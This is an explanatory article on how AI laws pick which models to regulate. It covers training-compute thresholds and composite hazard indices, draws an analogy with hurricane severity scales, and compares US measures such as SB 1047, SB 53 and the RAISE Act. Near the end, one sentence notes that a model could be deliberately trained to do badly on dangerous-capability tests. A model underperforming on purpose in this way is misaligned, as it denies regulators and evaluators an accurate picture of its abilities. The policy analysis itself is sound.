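# Training-compute thresholds and multi-factor hazard indices in AI regulation

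## What thresholds and indices measure, and what regulators use them for

AI laws in the European Union and some American states place extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or protect the model against theft. Each law needs a way to determine which models it covers. Most legislators have chosen a compute threshold, which is a cut-off on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Critics have proposed criteria based on several facts about a model, and some would combine those facts into one score, called a composite index.

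*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at the governor's request, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. Such rules are common outside AI. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and the EU puts heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. For AI, the working group sorts the candidate quantities by whether they describe the developer (number of employees), the resources used to make the model (money or compute), the model itself (such as its score on a test of hacking skill) or its impact (number of users).

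These quantities become known at different times. A developer can estimate training compute while still drawing up the budget, but test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. The timing matters for the law because a duty to guard a model against theft during training is of little use if the developer learns of it a year later. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run that the model will exceed a given threshold.

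Whether outsiders can check the figure is more disputed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a separate paper with the same main title, argue that compute is easy to check because companies that rent out computing hardware can see how much of it a customer used without seeing the model. The California working group points out that outsiders can repeat a test of a finished model, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's machines. Practice so far supports the sceptics, since according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators in all three jurisdictions it compares rely on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

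### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Drain cleaner is a hazard because it burns skin, wherever the bottle is kept. Exposure concerns who can come into contact with it. Accidental contact is more likely if the bottle is under the sink in a house with a toddler than if it is on a high shelf in a house of adults. Risk is how likely and how severe an injury is, given the liquid, the people within reach of it and safeguards such as a child-proof cap. A weak cleaner under that sink may therefore carry more risk than a strong one in a locked storeroom.

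An AI model's hazard lies mainly in what it can do, such as helping someone break into computer networks. Exposure depends on who could be harmed, which in turn depends on how many people or businesses use the model and whether anyone can download a copy. Heim and Koessler add the number and skill of malicious actors, society's capacity to cope with attacks and failures, and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. A count of training operations measures none of this directly, though they argue that there is an indirect link because people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily. Even so, compute is a better indicator of hazard than of risk, and two models with identical training compute can differ greatly in the harm they are likely to do.

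### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A single multiplication of two numbers is one such operation. Hardware makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, but training compute is a total, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI training, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 A100s running at that speed.

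For language models there is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. The 6 comes from two steps. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice as much again, so four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

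6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues compared this result with the 4.06 × 10^25 they got from a more detailed calculation, which accounts for the extra computation that long passages of text require. The two differ by about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters for any given token, the formula should include only the active parameters.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of processors by the running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 processor-hours. At 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate for 23 models that had both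 and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%.

What to include in the total is less settled than the arithmetic. The Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples for its own use and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments does not count. In distillation, a developer uses the outputs of a large "parent" model to teach a smaller one. The compute used to train the parent is also excluded from the smaller model's total, so a small model can gain abilities from compute that its total leaves out.

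Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, which is used in the long first phase when a model learns from general data. They argued in 2024 that later phases usually added around 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. That argument is weaker now. Erben and colleagues estimate that later phases took up roughly 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, and say they would not have expected this a year earlier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because later training and the compute used to answer questions have both grown in relative importance. None of the regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) examines imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

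### Why more compute has tended to mean more ability

A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text, comparing its prediction with the real token and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. Researchers call the size of its remaining errors the loss. With more compute, a developer can use more parameters and more text, and the loss falls along a fairly regular curve known as a scaling law. Predicting text well requires grammar, facts and some reasoning, so models with a lower loss have generally done better on practical tasks, though this improvement is much less smooth. For example, early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved abruptly.

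Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on the grounds that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "only a very crude proxy" for risk. The relation between compute and capability also changes over time. The law journal article cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, three years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given ability to a sixteenth, and a model well below a fixed threshold could do what once took a model well above it.

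### Four kinds of rule

Legislators can turn measurements of this kind into a legal test in four ways.

1. One cut-off: the rule covers every model above a stated value of one quantity, such as 10^26 operations, the general limit in a United States executive order of 2023 that the next president revoked.
2. Several cut-offs joined by "and" or by "or": SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, required more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million.
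3. A composite index with a cut-off: a stated formula turns several measurements into one score, as in a proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* to derive a capability score from a model's results on several standard tests.
4. Case-by-case judgement from a list of criteria: officials weigh factors that the law names, without a formula, as the EU AI Act allows for models that its compute test does not reach.

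Adding factors to a rule does not necessarily widen its coverage. A condition added with "and" can only remove models from the rule's scope, while one added with "or" can only bring models in. An index can do either, depending on how it combines its factors. For example, a hypothetical model might rate 4 for compute, 5 for capability and 9 for reach, on scales from 0 to 10, under a rule with a cut-off of 7. A weighted sum multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights of one third, the model scores 6 and the rule leaves it out, because the two modest ratings offset the very high one. A maximum rule uses only the highest rating, so the model scores 9 and is covered. Choosing between these formulas means deciding whether large reach is worrying on its own, which is more a policy question than a technical one.

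Timing also limits the choice of measure. A developer can check before training whether a planned model will exceed a compute threshold. An index that includes test results or user numbers can't be fully calculated until those data exist, and officials' judgements are even harder to predict.

### False negatives, false positives and filters

Any of these rules can leave out a dangerous case (a false negative) or cover a harmless one (a false positive). With a single cut-off, a regulator can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Lowering the cut-off covers more dangerous models but also more harmless ones.

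Some classification errors are random. Under the Commission's 30% margin, a provider could report in good faith 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10^25, and another provider could err in the opposite direction. Better measurement would remove both errors. Systematic errors, by contrast, share a cause and affect a recognisable kind of case. One example, from the law journal article, is small models trained on biological or chemical data, some of which may be dangerous although their training takes very little compute. Counting their operations more accurately would not help, because a correct count still puts them below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would also cover a great many ordinary models.

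How much such errors matter depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Suppose ten of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a threshold covers 100 models, including nine of the ten. It produces 91 false positives and one false negative. If crossing the threshold settles a model's legal status, the developers of the 91 harmless models must meet the full set of duties. If it only triggers a notification and a closer examination, examiners can release those 91 after looking at 100 models instead of 1,000. American environmental regulators use a similar initial filter when they first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carry out a full risk assessment.

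Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on this ground. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that more precise tests of the model should decide which safeguards it ultimately needs. The California working group is more skeptical of compute but reaches a similar position. It says regulators should not use compute alone and that, if they use it at all, it may work best as an easy first screen. Everyone who commented on compute thresholds in response to the group's draft accepted that they have significant flaws, including those who called them necessary.

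A filter's false positives are much easier to excuse than its false negatives. A second examination can clear a harmless model, but the tenth dangerous model in the example is never examined. A regulator can address this by setting the threshold low or by adding another way to select models for examination. The EU AI Act does the latter by allowing the Commission to designate models that fall below the Act's presumption at 10^25 FLOP. A low threshold requires more examinations, which take skilled staff. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it selects the ten to twenty most advanced models.

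## Hurricanes: a scale based on wind alone and a scale based on three hazards

Regulators have few AI disasters against which to check a compute threshold. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, have graded storms mainly by wind speed for half a century, and they can compare the grade of each storm that reaches land with the recorded deaths and losses.

### The Saffir-Simpson scale

Hurricane Camille killed 256 people in 1969, after forecasters had warned the American Gulf coast using wind speeds and barometric readings that residents found hard to interpret. Local authorities told Robert Simpson, then director of the National Hurricane Center, that they wanted to know how destructive a storm would be. Herb Saffir, a structural engineer in Miami, was already working on a scale with five levels of wind damage to buildings. Simpson added flooding and storm surge, the rise in sea level when a storm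 pushes water ashore. The scale appeared in a journal in 1974, according to *Category 6*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode on its history.

Today the category depends only on the storm's maximum sustained wind, which is its highest one-minute average wind speed. The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* starts Category 1 at 74 miles per hour, Category 2 at 96, Category 3 at 111, Category 4 at 130 and Category 5 at 157. Storms of Category 3 and above count as major hurricanes. Damage rises roughly fourfold with each category. A well-built house may lose shingles and gutters in a Category 1 storm, while a Category 5 storm destroys a high percentage of framed houses.

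Until 2010, each category on the Saffir-Simpson scale also included a typical range of storm surge heights. But surge depends on more than wind speed, including how far the strong winds extend, the storm's speed and angle of approach, and the depth of the water near the coast. Hurricane Charley struck Florida in 2004 as a Category 4, but its hurricane-force winds reached at most 25 miles from its center and its surge peaked at about 7 feet. Hurricane Ike struck Texas in 2008 as a Category 2, but its hurricane-force winds reached as far as 125 miles and its surge peaked at about 20 feet. Both surges were well outside the ranges for their categories, according to the National Hurricane Center's background paper, *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*. The Center therefore removed surge and flooding from the scale.

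It also removed the figures for central pressure, the air pressure in the middle of the storm, which is lower in stronger storms. Forecasters had used pressure as a stand-in for wind in the 1970s and 1980s because aircraft did not routinely provide accurate wind measurements until 1990. Pressure may still carry information that peak wind leaves out. In the last 18 hours before Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana in 2005, its maximum wind fell by 27%, from 150 to 110 knots. Its central pressure rose only from 902 to 920 millibars, which reduced the shortfall from normal sea-level pressure (about 1,013 millibars) by about 16%. Katrina's winds also covered nearly as wide an area at landfall as they had the day before. Pressure was a better guide than peak wind to how dangerous Katrina remained, but one storm cannot show that pressure generally predicts damage better.

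### Storms that the wind scale underrates

Katrina was a Category 5 hurricane over the Gulf of Mexico but had weakened to Category 3 by landfall. Knabb, Rhome and Brown's *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina*, the official account, describes it as exceptionally large. Its surge reached 8.6 metres, levees around New Orleans failed, and the city flooded. The first official report counted more than 1,800 deaths, but the Hurricane Center lowered the count to 1,392 in 2023 (FOX Weather, *Hurricane Katrina death toll drops, Hurricane Maria fatalities rise*). Losses were about $125 billion. Hebert, Weinzapfel and Chambers's *Hurricane Severity Index* notes that Katrina did considerably more damage than Camille had done as a Category 5. Coastal residents found it hard to believe that "only a Category 3 hurricane" could do so much damage.

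Hurricane Florence weakened in a similar way in 2018, from Category 4 at sea to Category 1 when it reached North Carolina. Stewart and Berg (2019), in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Florence*, attribute 22 deaths directly to the storm. Flooding caused 17 of them, according to the breakdown in The Garden Island, a Hawaiian newspaper. The damage came to about $24 billion. The expected rain and surge had not eased as the wind dropped, so forecasters at the Hurricane Center avoided describing the storm as weakening. Robbie Berg, who works on warnings there, told 99% Invisible that the headlines announced a downgrade to Category 1 anyway.

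Katrina and Florence fit a wider pattern. *Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones* (Bloemendaal et al., 2021) cites figures showing that storm surge accounts for 49% of deaths from tropical cyclones (the general term for hurricanes and similar storms) in the United States, rainfall for 27%, and wind for 8%. A scale that measures only wind will therefore systematically underrate storms whose main hazard is water.

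The Hurricane Center presents the wind-based scale as a guide to wind damage and warns that hurricanes of every category can bring deadly floods. But people also treat the category as a measure of overall danger and use it to decide whether to evacuate, a decision it was not designed to settle. Jennifer Collins, who studies evacuations at the University of South Florida, found that people stayed in high-risk areas unless a storm was at least a Category 3, as reported in WUSF's *A USF researcher suggests a new hurricane measuring scale* (2025).

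### The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale

Bloemendaal et al., a Dutch and American team that includes Collins, proposed replacing the wind-only scale with a composite index, the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which works in three steps.

1. Grade wind, surge and rain separately from 0 to 5.
2. Convert each grade into points.
3. Add up the points and read the final category, from 0 to 6, off the total.

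The table gives the cut-offs and points from Bloemendaal's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Weathering the Storm*. The wind column uses the Saffir-Simpson scale unchanged, and each cut-off is the lowest value for its grade.

| Grade | Wind (mph) | Surge (m) | Rain (mm) | Points for the grade | Lowest total for this final category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | – | – | 80 |
| 5 | 157 | 4.00 | 750 | 40 | 40 |
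| 4 | 130 | 3.15 | 589 | 20 | 18 |
| 3 | 111 | 2.35 | 426 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 96 | 1.55 | 263 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 74 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Florence shows how this works. At landfall it had winds of 41 metres per second (about 92 miles per hour), a surge of 3.35 metres and 913 millimetres of rain. Those earn grades of 1, 4 and 5, which convert to 0.5, 20 and 40 points. The total is 60.5, so the Category 1 hurricane becomes a Category 5. (The published example prints the total as 65.5, a slip that does not affect the category.)

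The scale converts grades to points because simply adding the grades would rank a storm with three grades of 2, which total 6, above a storm with grades of 5, 0 and 0, which total 5. In points, the first storm gets 7.5 and the second gets 40. Each step from grade 2 upwards at least doubles the points, so the final category can never fall below the highest grade. The scale is therefore close to a maximum rule, with an increase for storms that are dangerous in more than one way. If two hazards tie for the highest grade, and that grade is 3 or more, the final category goes up by one. Two 3s make a Category 4, and two 5s make a Category 6. A 5 with two 4s also makes a Category 6.

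Bloemendaal et al. applied the scale to 90 landfalls between 1996 and 2018. The category stayed the same for 27 and rose by one or two steps for 55. It rose by three steps for five landfalls, by four for one, and by five for two, both by Tropical Storm Allison, which flooded Texas and Louisiana in 2001. None fell, because the final grade can't be lower than the wind grade. Sixteen of the 20 costliest storms to hit the United States in that period rated Category 3 or higher on the new scale, including nine of the ten costliest.

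That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a scale that can only raise grades is bound to do well on a list of costly storms. Judging the scale properly also requires knowing how many storms that did little damage now count as major, which the paper does not report. The team used some storms, such as Allison, both to set the cut-offs and to demonstrate the scale. Extensive research supported the wind cut-offs, but no comparable work existed for surge and rain, so the team chose the top and bottom values by judgement and spaced the rest evenly.

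Hurricane Sandy, which caused more than $70 billion of damage in 2012, was the only storm in the top ten that did not reach Category 3. At landfall it was a Category 1 on the wind scale and only a Category 2 on the new one. Most of the damage was about 150 kilometres north of there, around New York City, where the shape of the coast drove the surge above 4 metres. The grade for that stretch of coast would have been 5, and Bloemendaal et al. intend forecasters to grade each place separately. But much of the loss came from the number of people and buildings in the water's path. The new scale measures three hazards instead of one but leaves out this exposure, so it does not measure risk.

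It can also understate the danger when hazards make each other worse. For example, when a high surge stops rivers from draining into the sea, moderate rain can cause a serious flood inland. A storm graded 2 for all three hazards would remain a Category 2, no matter how much the hazards worsened each other.

### A test on 4,000 coastal residents

Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, tested whether the new scale would help people make better decisions. They published their hypotheses in advance and recruited 4,000 people online from US states on the Gulf and East coasts in the autumn of 2024. Each participant read warnings about ten invented hurricanes approaching an imaginary home town. Half saw the Saffir-Simpson category and half saw the new one. All the warnings stated the expected wind, surge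 and rain, but those in the new format also gave a grade for each. Within each half, some participants saw a graphic and others saw only text, but the graphic made no significant difference to their intention to evacuate.

Participants who used the new scale correctly named the main hazard in 3.7 of the ten storms on average, compared with 1.3 for those who used the old one. Both scores are low, perhaps because some storms had two equally severe hazards and the marking accepted only one answer. Under looser marking, the average for all participants doubled, and those who used the new scale still scored higher.

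The new scale had mixed effects on people's willingness to evacuate. In the four storms that it rated at least two categories higher, participants who saw it were slightly more willing to leave (4.3 versus 4.1 on a five-point scale). In the two storms that both scales put in the same category, they were less willing (2.7 versus 3.1), although the researchers had predicted no difference. The researchers suggest that a surge of 8 feet sounds less alarming when it is labeled "Category 2". They also say that the weaker response to Category 3 storms needs further study, because many people use that category as their cue to leave.

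The reassurance may even have been mistaken under the scale's own rules. One of those two storms had winds of 120 miles per hour, a grade of 3, and a surge of 8 feet, which was graded 2 in the experiment. But 8 feet is 2.44 metres, which is also a 3 under the 2021 cut-offs, and two grades of 3 would have made the storm a Category 4.

Participants who saw the new scale chose to protect their homes with sandbags slightly more often, in an average of 3.24 of the four higher-rated storms, compared with 3.16 for the other participants. The difference did not meet the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance. All these answers are what people said they would do when they were in no danger. Mol and colleagues conclude that forecasters should strongly consider changing scales. There is good evidence that people understand more with the new scale, but much weaker evidence that they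 would act better.

### The Hurricane Center's reply

The National Hurricane Center (2012) rejected combined scales before this one existed. It argued that wind, surge and inland flooding call for different responses, and that people can't tell from a combined grade which hazard is coming or what to do. It preferred to warn of each hazard separately and was then experimenting with a storm surge warning and a map of expected flooding. Such surge warnings are now in use. When WUSF asked about the new scale in 2025, a spokesperson for the center replied that several hazards would be hard to capture in one scale and that the center's products focus on each hazard individually.

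There is also a case for simplicity. When rejecting a sixth category for extreme winds, Berg told 99% Invisible that people can absorb five levels but find a scale with too many harder to interpret. A rule for combining three grades is even harder to interpret. WUSF's article on the new scale puts an example storm with grades of 3, 3 and 4 in Category 5, but the published points for those grades add up to 38, which makes it a Category 4.

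Supporters of the new scale can answer that forecasters could publish the separate grades alongside the final category, as the warnings in the experiment did. But it is then hard to tell what the combined number adds. Participants who saw the new scale received both a different overall category and three separate grades, and the grades alone could explain why they were better at naming the main hazard. Testing this would require a third group that saw the wind category and the separate grades but no combined number. However, the headlines about Florence suggest that people focus on a single number when one is available, even when there are separate warnings. If so, it would be better for that number to take account of water.

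### Four rules applied to five AI systems

A forecaster can issue separate warnings for three hazards and let each household decide how to respond, but a legal duty either applies to a developer or does not. A regulator who measures several factors therefore needs a rule for combining them to decide whether the duty applies. The table below gives invented ratings, from 0 to 10, for five AI systems. "Specialist ability" means dangerous ability in one field, such as biology.

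| Invented system | Compute | Specialist ability | Reach | Average | Highest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 9 | 108 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5.3 | 9 | 108 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4.7 | 9 | 54 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 8 | 32 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 125 |

A compute cut-off of 7 selects A and D, although D gives a regulator little reason for concern beyond the amount of compute used to train it. The cut-off leaves out B, the dangerous specialist, and C, which has by far the most users.

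Requiring an average score of at least 5 selects A, B and E but excludes C, despite its 9 for reach. This is a weighted sum with equal weights, a method also used in scored questionnaires. The result is sensitive to the weights. If reach counts twice as much as each of the other factors, C rises to 5.75 and is selected, while B falls to 4.75 and is excluded.

A maximum rule with a cut-off of 9 selects A, B and C, the three systems with one extreme rating each, but not E. Multiplying the three ratings puts E first with 125, ahead of A and B with 108 each, C with 54 and D with 32. A regulator that used the product and had time to examine only one system would therefore choose E, which neither the compute cut-off nor the maximum rule selects.

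Which of these rules is right depends on how the factors cause harm. A maximum rule suits factors that can each do serious harm alone, as hurricane hazards mostly can. Allison had grades of 0 for wind, 1 for surge and 5 for rain, and their average of 2 would not have shown that the flood was catastrophic. A weighted sum suits factors whose harms add up, as wind damage and water damage both add to a repair bill, but the ratings must be in proportion to the harm. If each category of wind does four times the damage of the one below, then averaging a 5 and a 1 to get 3 badly understates the bill.

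Multiplication suits factors that do harm only in combination. A model that could help someone make a weapon does no harm of this kind if nobody with bad intentions can use it, and neither does a popular model that lacks the ability. A zero for either factor should therefore make the result zero. This works only if a rating of 0 means the factor is absent. If 5 were added to every rating, so that the scale ran from 5 to 15, A and B would come to 1,008 and E to 1,000. E would lose first place even though the systems had not changed.

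For AI, compute is only a proxy for ability, so adding it to a direct measure of ability, or multiplying the two, may count the same thing twice. The risk of misuse depends on ability and reach together, but reach alone may be enough to create a risk when many businesses depend on one model that could fail. A regulator could therefore score each kind of harm separately and examine any system that scores high on any of them. Multiplying ability by reach gives misuse scores of 27 for B, 25 for E, 18 for C, 12 for A and 4 for D. For dependence on a single model, reach alone puts C first. The compute cut-off, the average and the maximum rule all selected system A, but it ranks fourth for misuse and third for dependence.

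## The 10^26 threshold in United States law

American lawmakers have tried several ways of combining compute with other factors, and most start from a threshold of 10^26 operations. That number comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

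Companies above either limit had to tell the government about training runs they had started or planned. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. They had to share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not require such tests, but Heim and Koessler point out that a company with no results to report would have looked irresponsible.

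The general limit was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts it at roughly five times the training compute of GPT-4, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported crossing it. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

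### SB 1047 adds a cost condition

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in early 2024. In its final form, the bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost condition because computing gets cheaper every year, and small companies would eventually be able to afford 10^26 operations.

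The two conditions would have drifted apart over time. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, if a developer rented Nvidia H100 processors at $1.80 an hour. At that price a model needs about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. They also cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. On that trend, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 operations after 2.1 years and 5.7 × 10^26 after 4.2 years. The effective threshold would have kept rising while better algorithms reduced the compute needed for any given ability. (They call their rental price optimistic. Above about $2.60 an hour, the cost condition would have excluded nothing at first.)

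The bill would have required developers of models above the threshold to submit a plan for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to take reasonable care to prevent them. The attorney general could have sued for damages after a failure. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts this provision among the bill's most controversial.

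Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to which models the bill covered as well as to the duties it imposed. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He then convened the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which advised against basing thresholds on compute alone.

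### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, with the same compute threshold. A California State Assembly analysis describes it as narrower than SB 1047 and as an attempt to enact the working group's recommendations. SB 53 replaces the cost condition with a revenue condition that works differently.

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Heim and Koessler would leave out. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

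SB 53 gives every frontier developer some duties, although CSIS describes it as covering only those above the revenue limit. With every new model, each developer must publish a short report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Each must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

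Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe, what it does about them, how it secures the weights and how it manages models it uses internally. These companies also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use.

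The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same two figures. An earlier version copied SB 1047's compute and cost conditions and also covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train. CSIS links that addition to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. The distillation clause would have missed small, powerful models made by any other technique, and the final version dropped it.

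Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law uses California's definitions almost word for word but adds to the duties. Frontier developers of any size must report incidents within 72 hours. From 2028, large ones must also pay for an independent audit every year, and neither the developer nor the audit firm may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

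| Measure | Compute | Second condition | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 (10^23 for biological sequence data) | None | Notify the government, report security measures and test results | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Over 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million | Safety plan, reasonable care, ability to shut down | Vetoed September 2024 |
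| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties only | Model and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | Signed September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports | Signed December 2025 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Over 10^26 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a yearly audit of large developers | Signed July 2026 |

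A Massachusetts bill uses the same figures as these three laws. A Michigan bill uses spending thresholds instead of an operation count. It would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if the developer spent more than $100 million on compute for its models over the previous 12 months. CSIS reads this as an attempt to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, whose final training run was cheap but followed a long, costly series of experiments.

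Few models are known to meet the compute test. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number above 10^26 may well be higher, since many developers do not publish their training compute. The three known models belong to xAI and OpenAI, and CSIS expects both companies to exceed the revenue limit, so the revenue condition does not yet relieve any publicly known developer of any obligations.

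### Which developers each condition leaves out

The choice of second condition could matter a great deal for other companies. The table below applies three tests to four invented developers, using Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of compute. The last column shows the results of a test based on spending alone, which two American scholars have proposed to replace compute thresholds.

| Invented developer | Largest model (operations) | Cost of its compute | Revenue last year | AI research spending | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Research spending over $1 billion |
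|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with rich investors | 2 × 10^26 | $140 million | $50 million | $1.5 billion | Covered | Light duties | Covered |
| Software company | 1.2 × 10^26 | $84 million | $3 billion | $600 million | Not covered | All duties | Not covered |
| Efficient AI company | 8 × 10^25 | $56 million | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small biology company | 10^24 | $0.7 million | $5 million | $10 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

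SB 1047 would have applied only if all its conditions were met, so the software company would have had no duties under it even though its model passed the compute test. SB 53 places lighter duties on every developer that passes the compute test and heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million, so the start-up has only the lighter ones. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose revenue first passed $500 million during 2027 would take on the heavier duties in 2028.

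Revenue is a reasonable sign that a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but a poor sign of danger. The start-up has the most compute-intensive model of the four and could release it before earning anything. SB 53 uses revenue as well as compute, following the California working group's advice not to use compute alone, but neither one measures what a model can do or how many people use it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires a system to meet all of its conditions. Under the Act's implementing decree, a system must reach 10^26 operations and meet criteria for how advanced its technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. The impact criterion comes closer to measuring risk than revenue does, but it can't bring in a dangerous system that falls below 10^26 operations.

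### The case for starting with compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds by citing the link between compute and ability, and they also argue that developers would find a threshold hard to evade without making a worse product. The law journal article largely shares this defence. A company that trains with less compute to stay below the threshold will, with the same methods, get a less capable and therefore less dangerous model. By contrast, it could lower a model's score on a particular test while leaving the model's abilities almost unchanged.

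Compute is also a single number that people can compare across models and years, whereas tests go out of date as models improve. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold automatically exempts universities and small firms.

An alternative is to test models directly for dangerous abilities. According to the law journal article, test results correspond more closely to risk than training compute does, but they probably could not be used to decide which models a law covers. Test questions sometimes appear in training data, which inflates scores, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the result. It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to prove that it lacks one. Evaluators have no standard method, and checking a result may require far more access to the model than developers like to give. A developer could also deliberately train a model to do badly on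 the tests.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues mainly that without some first filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which start-ups could least afford. It recommends setting the threshold above the training compute of current models and below that of the next generation, then testing any model that crosses it. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the regulator can raise the threshold and wait for the following generation.

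No model had crossed the executive order's threshold when it took effect. Heim and Koessler say that setting a threshold above every existing model focuses regulation on the models whose abilities are hardest to predict but may miss dangerous ones. The EU chose a lower threshold that covered the leading models of the time.

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that some models trained with little compute could be very dangerous, and that compute may one day stop being a useful proxy. They think most AI rules, including those on privacy, copyright and discrimination in hiring, should not depend on compute at all. They see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, and would consider raising it if there were evidence that the covered models are harmless or if more small companies crossed it.

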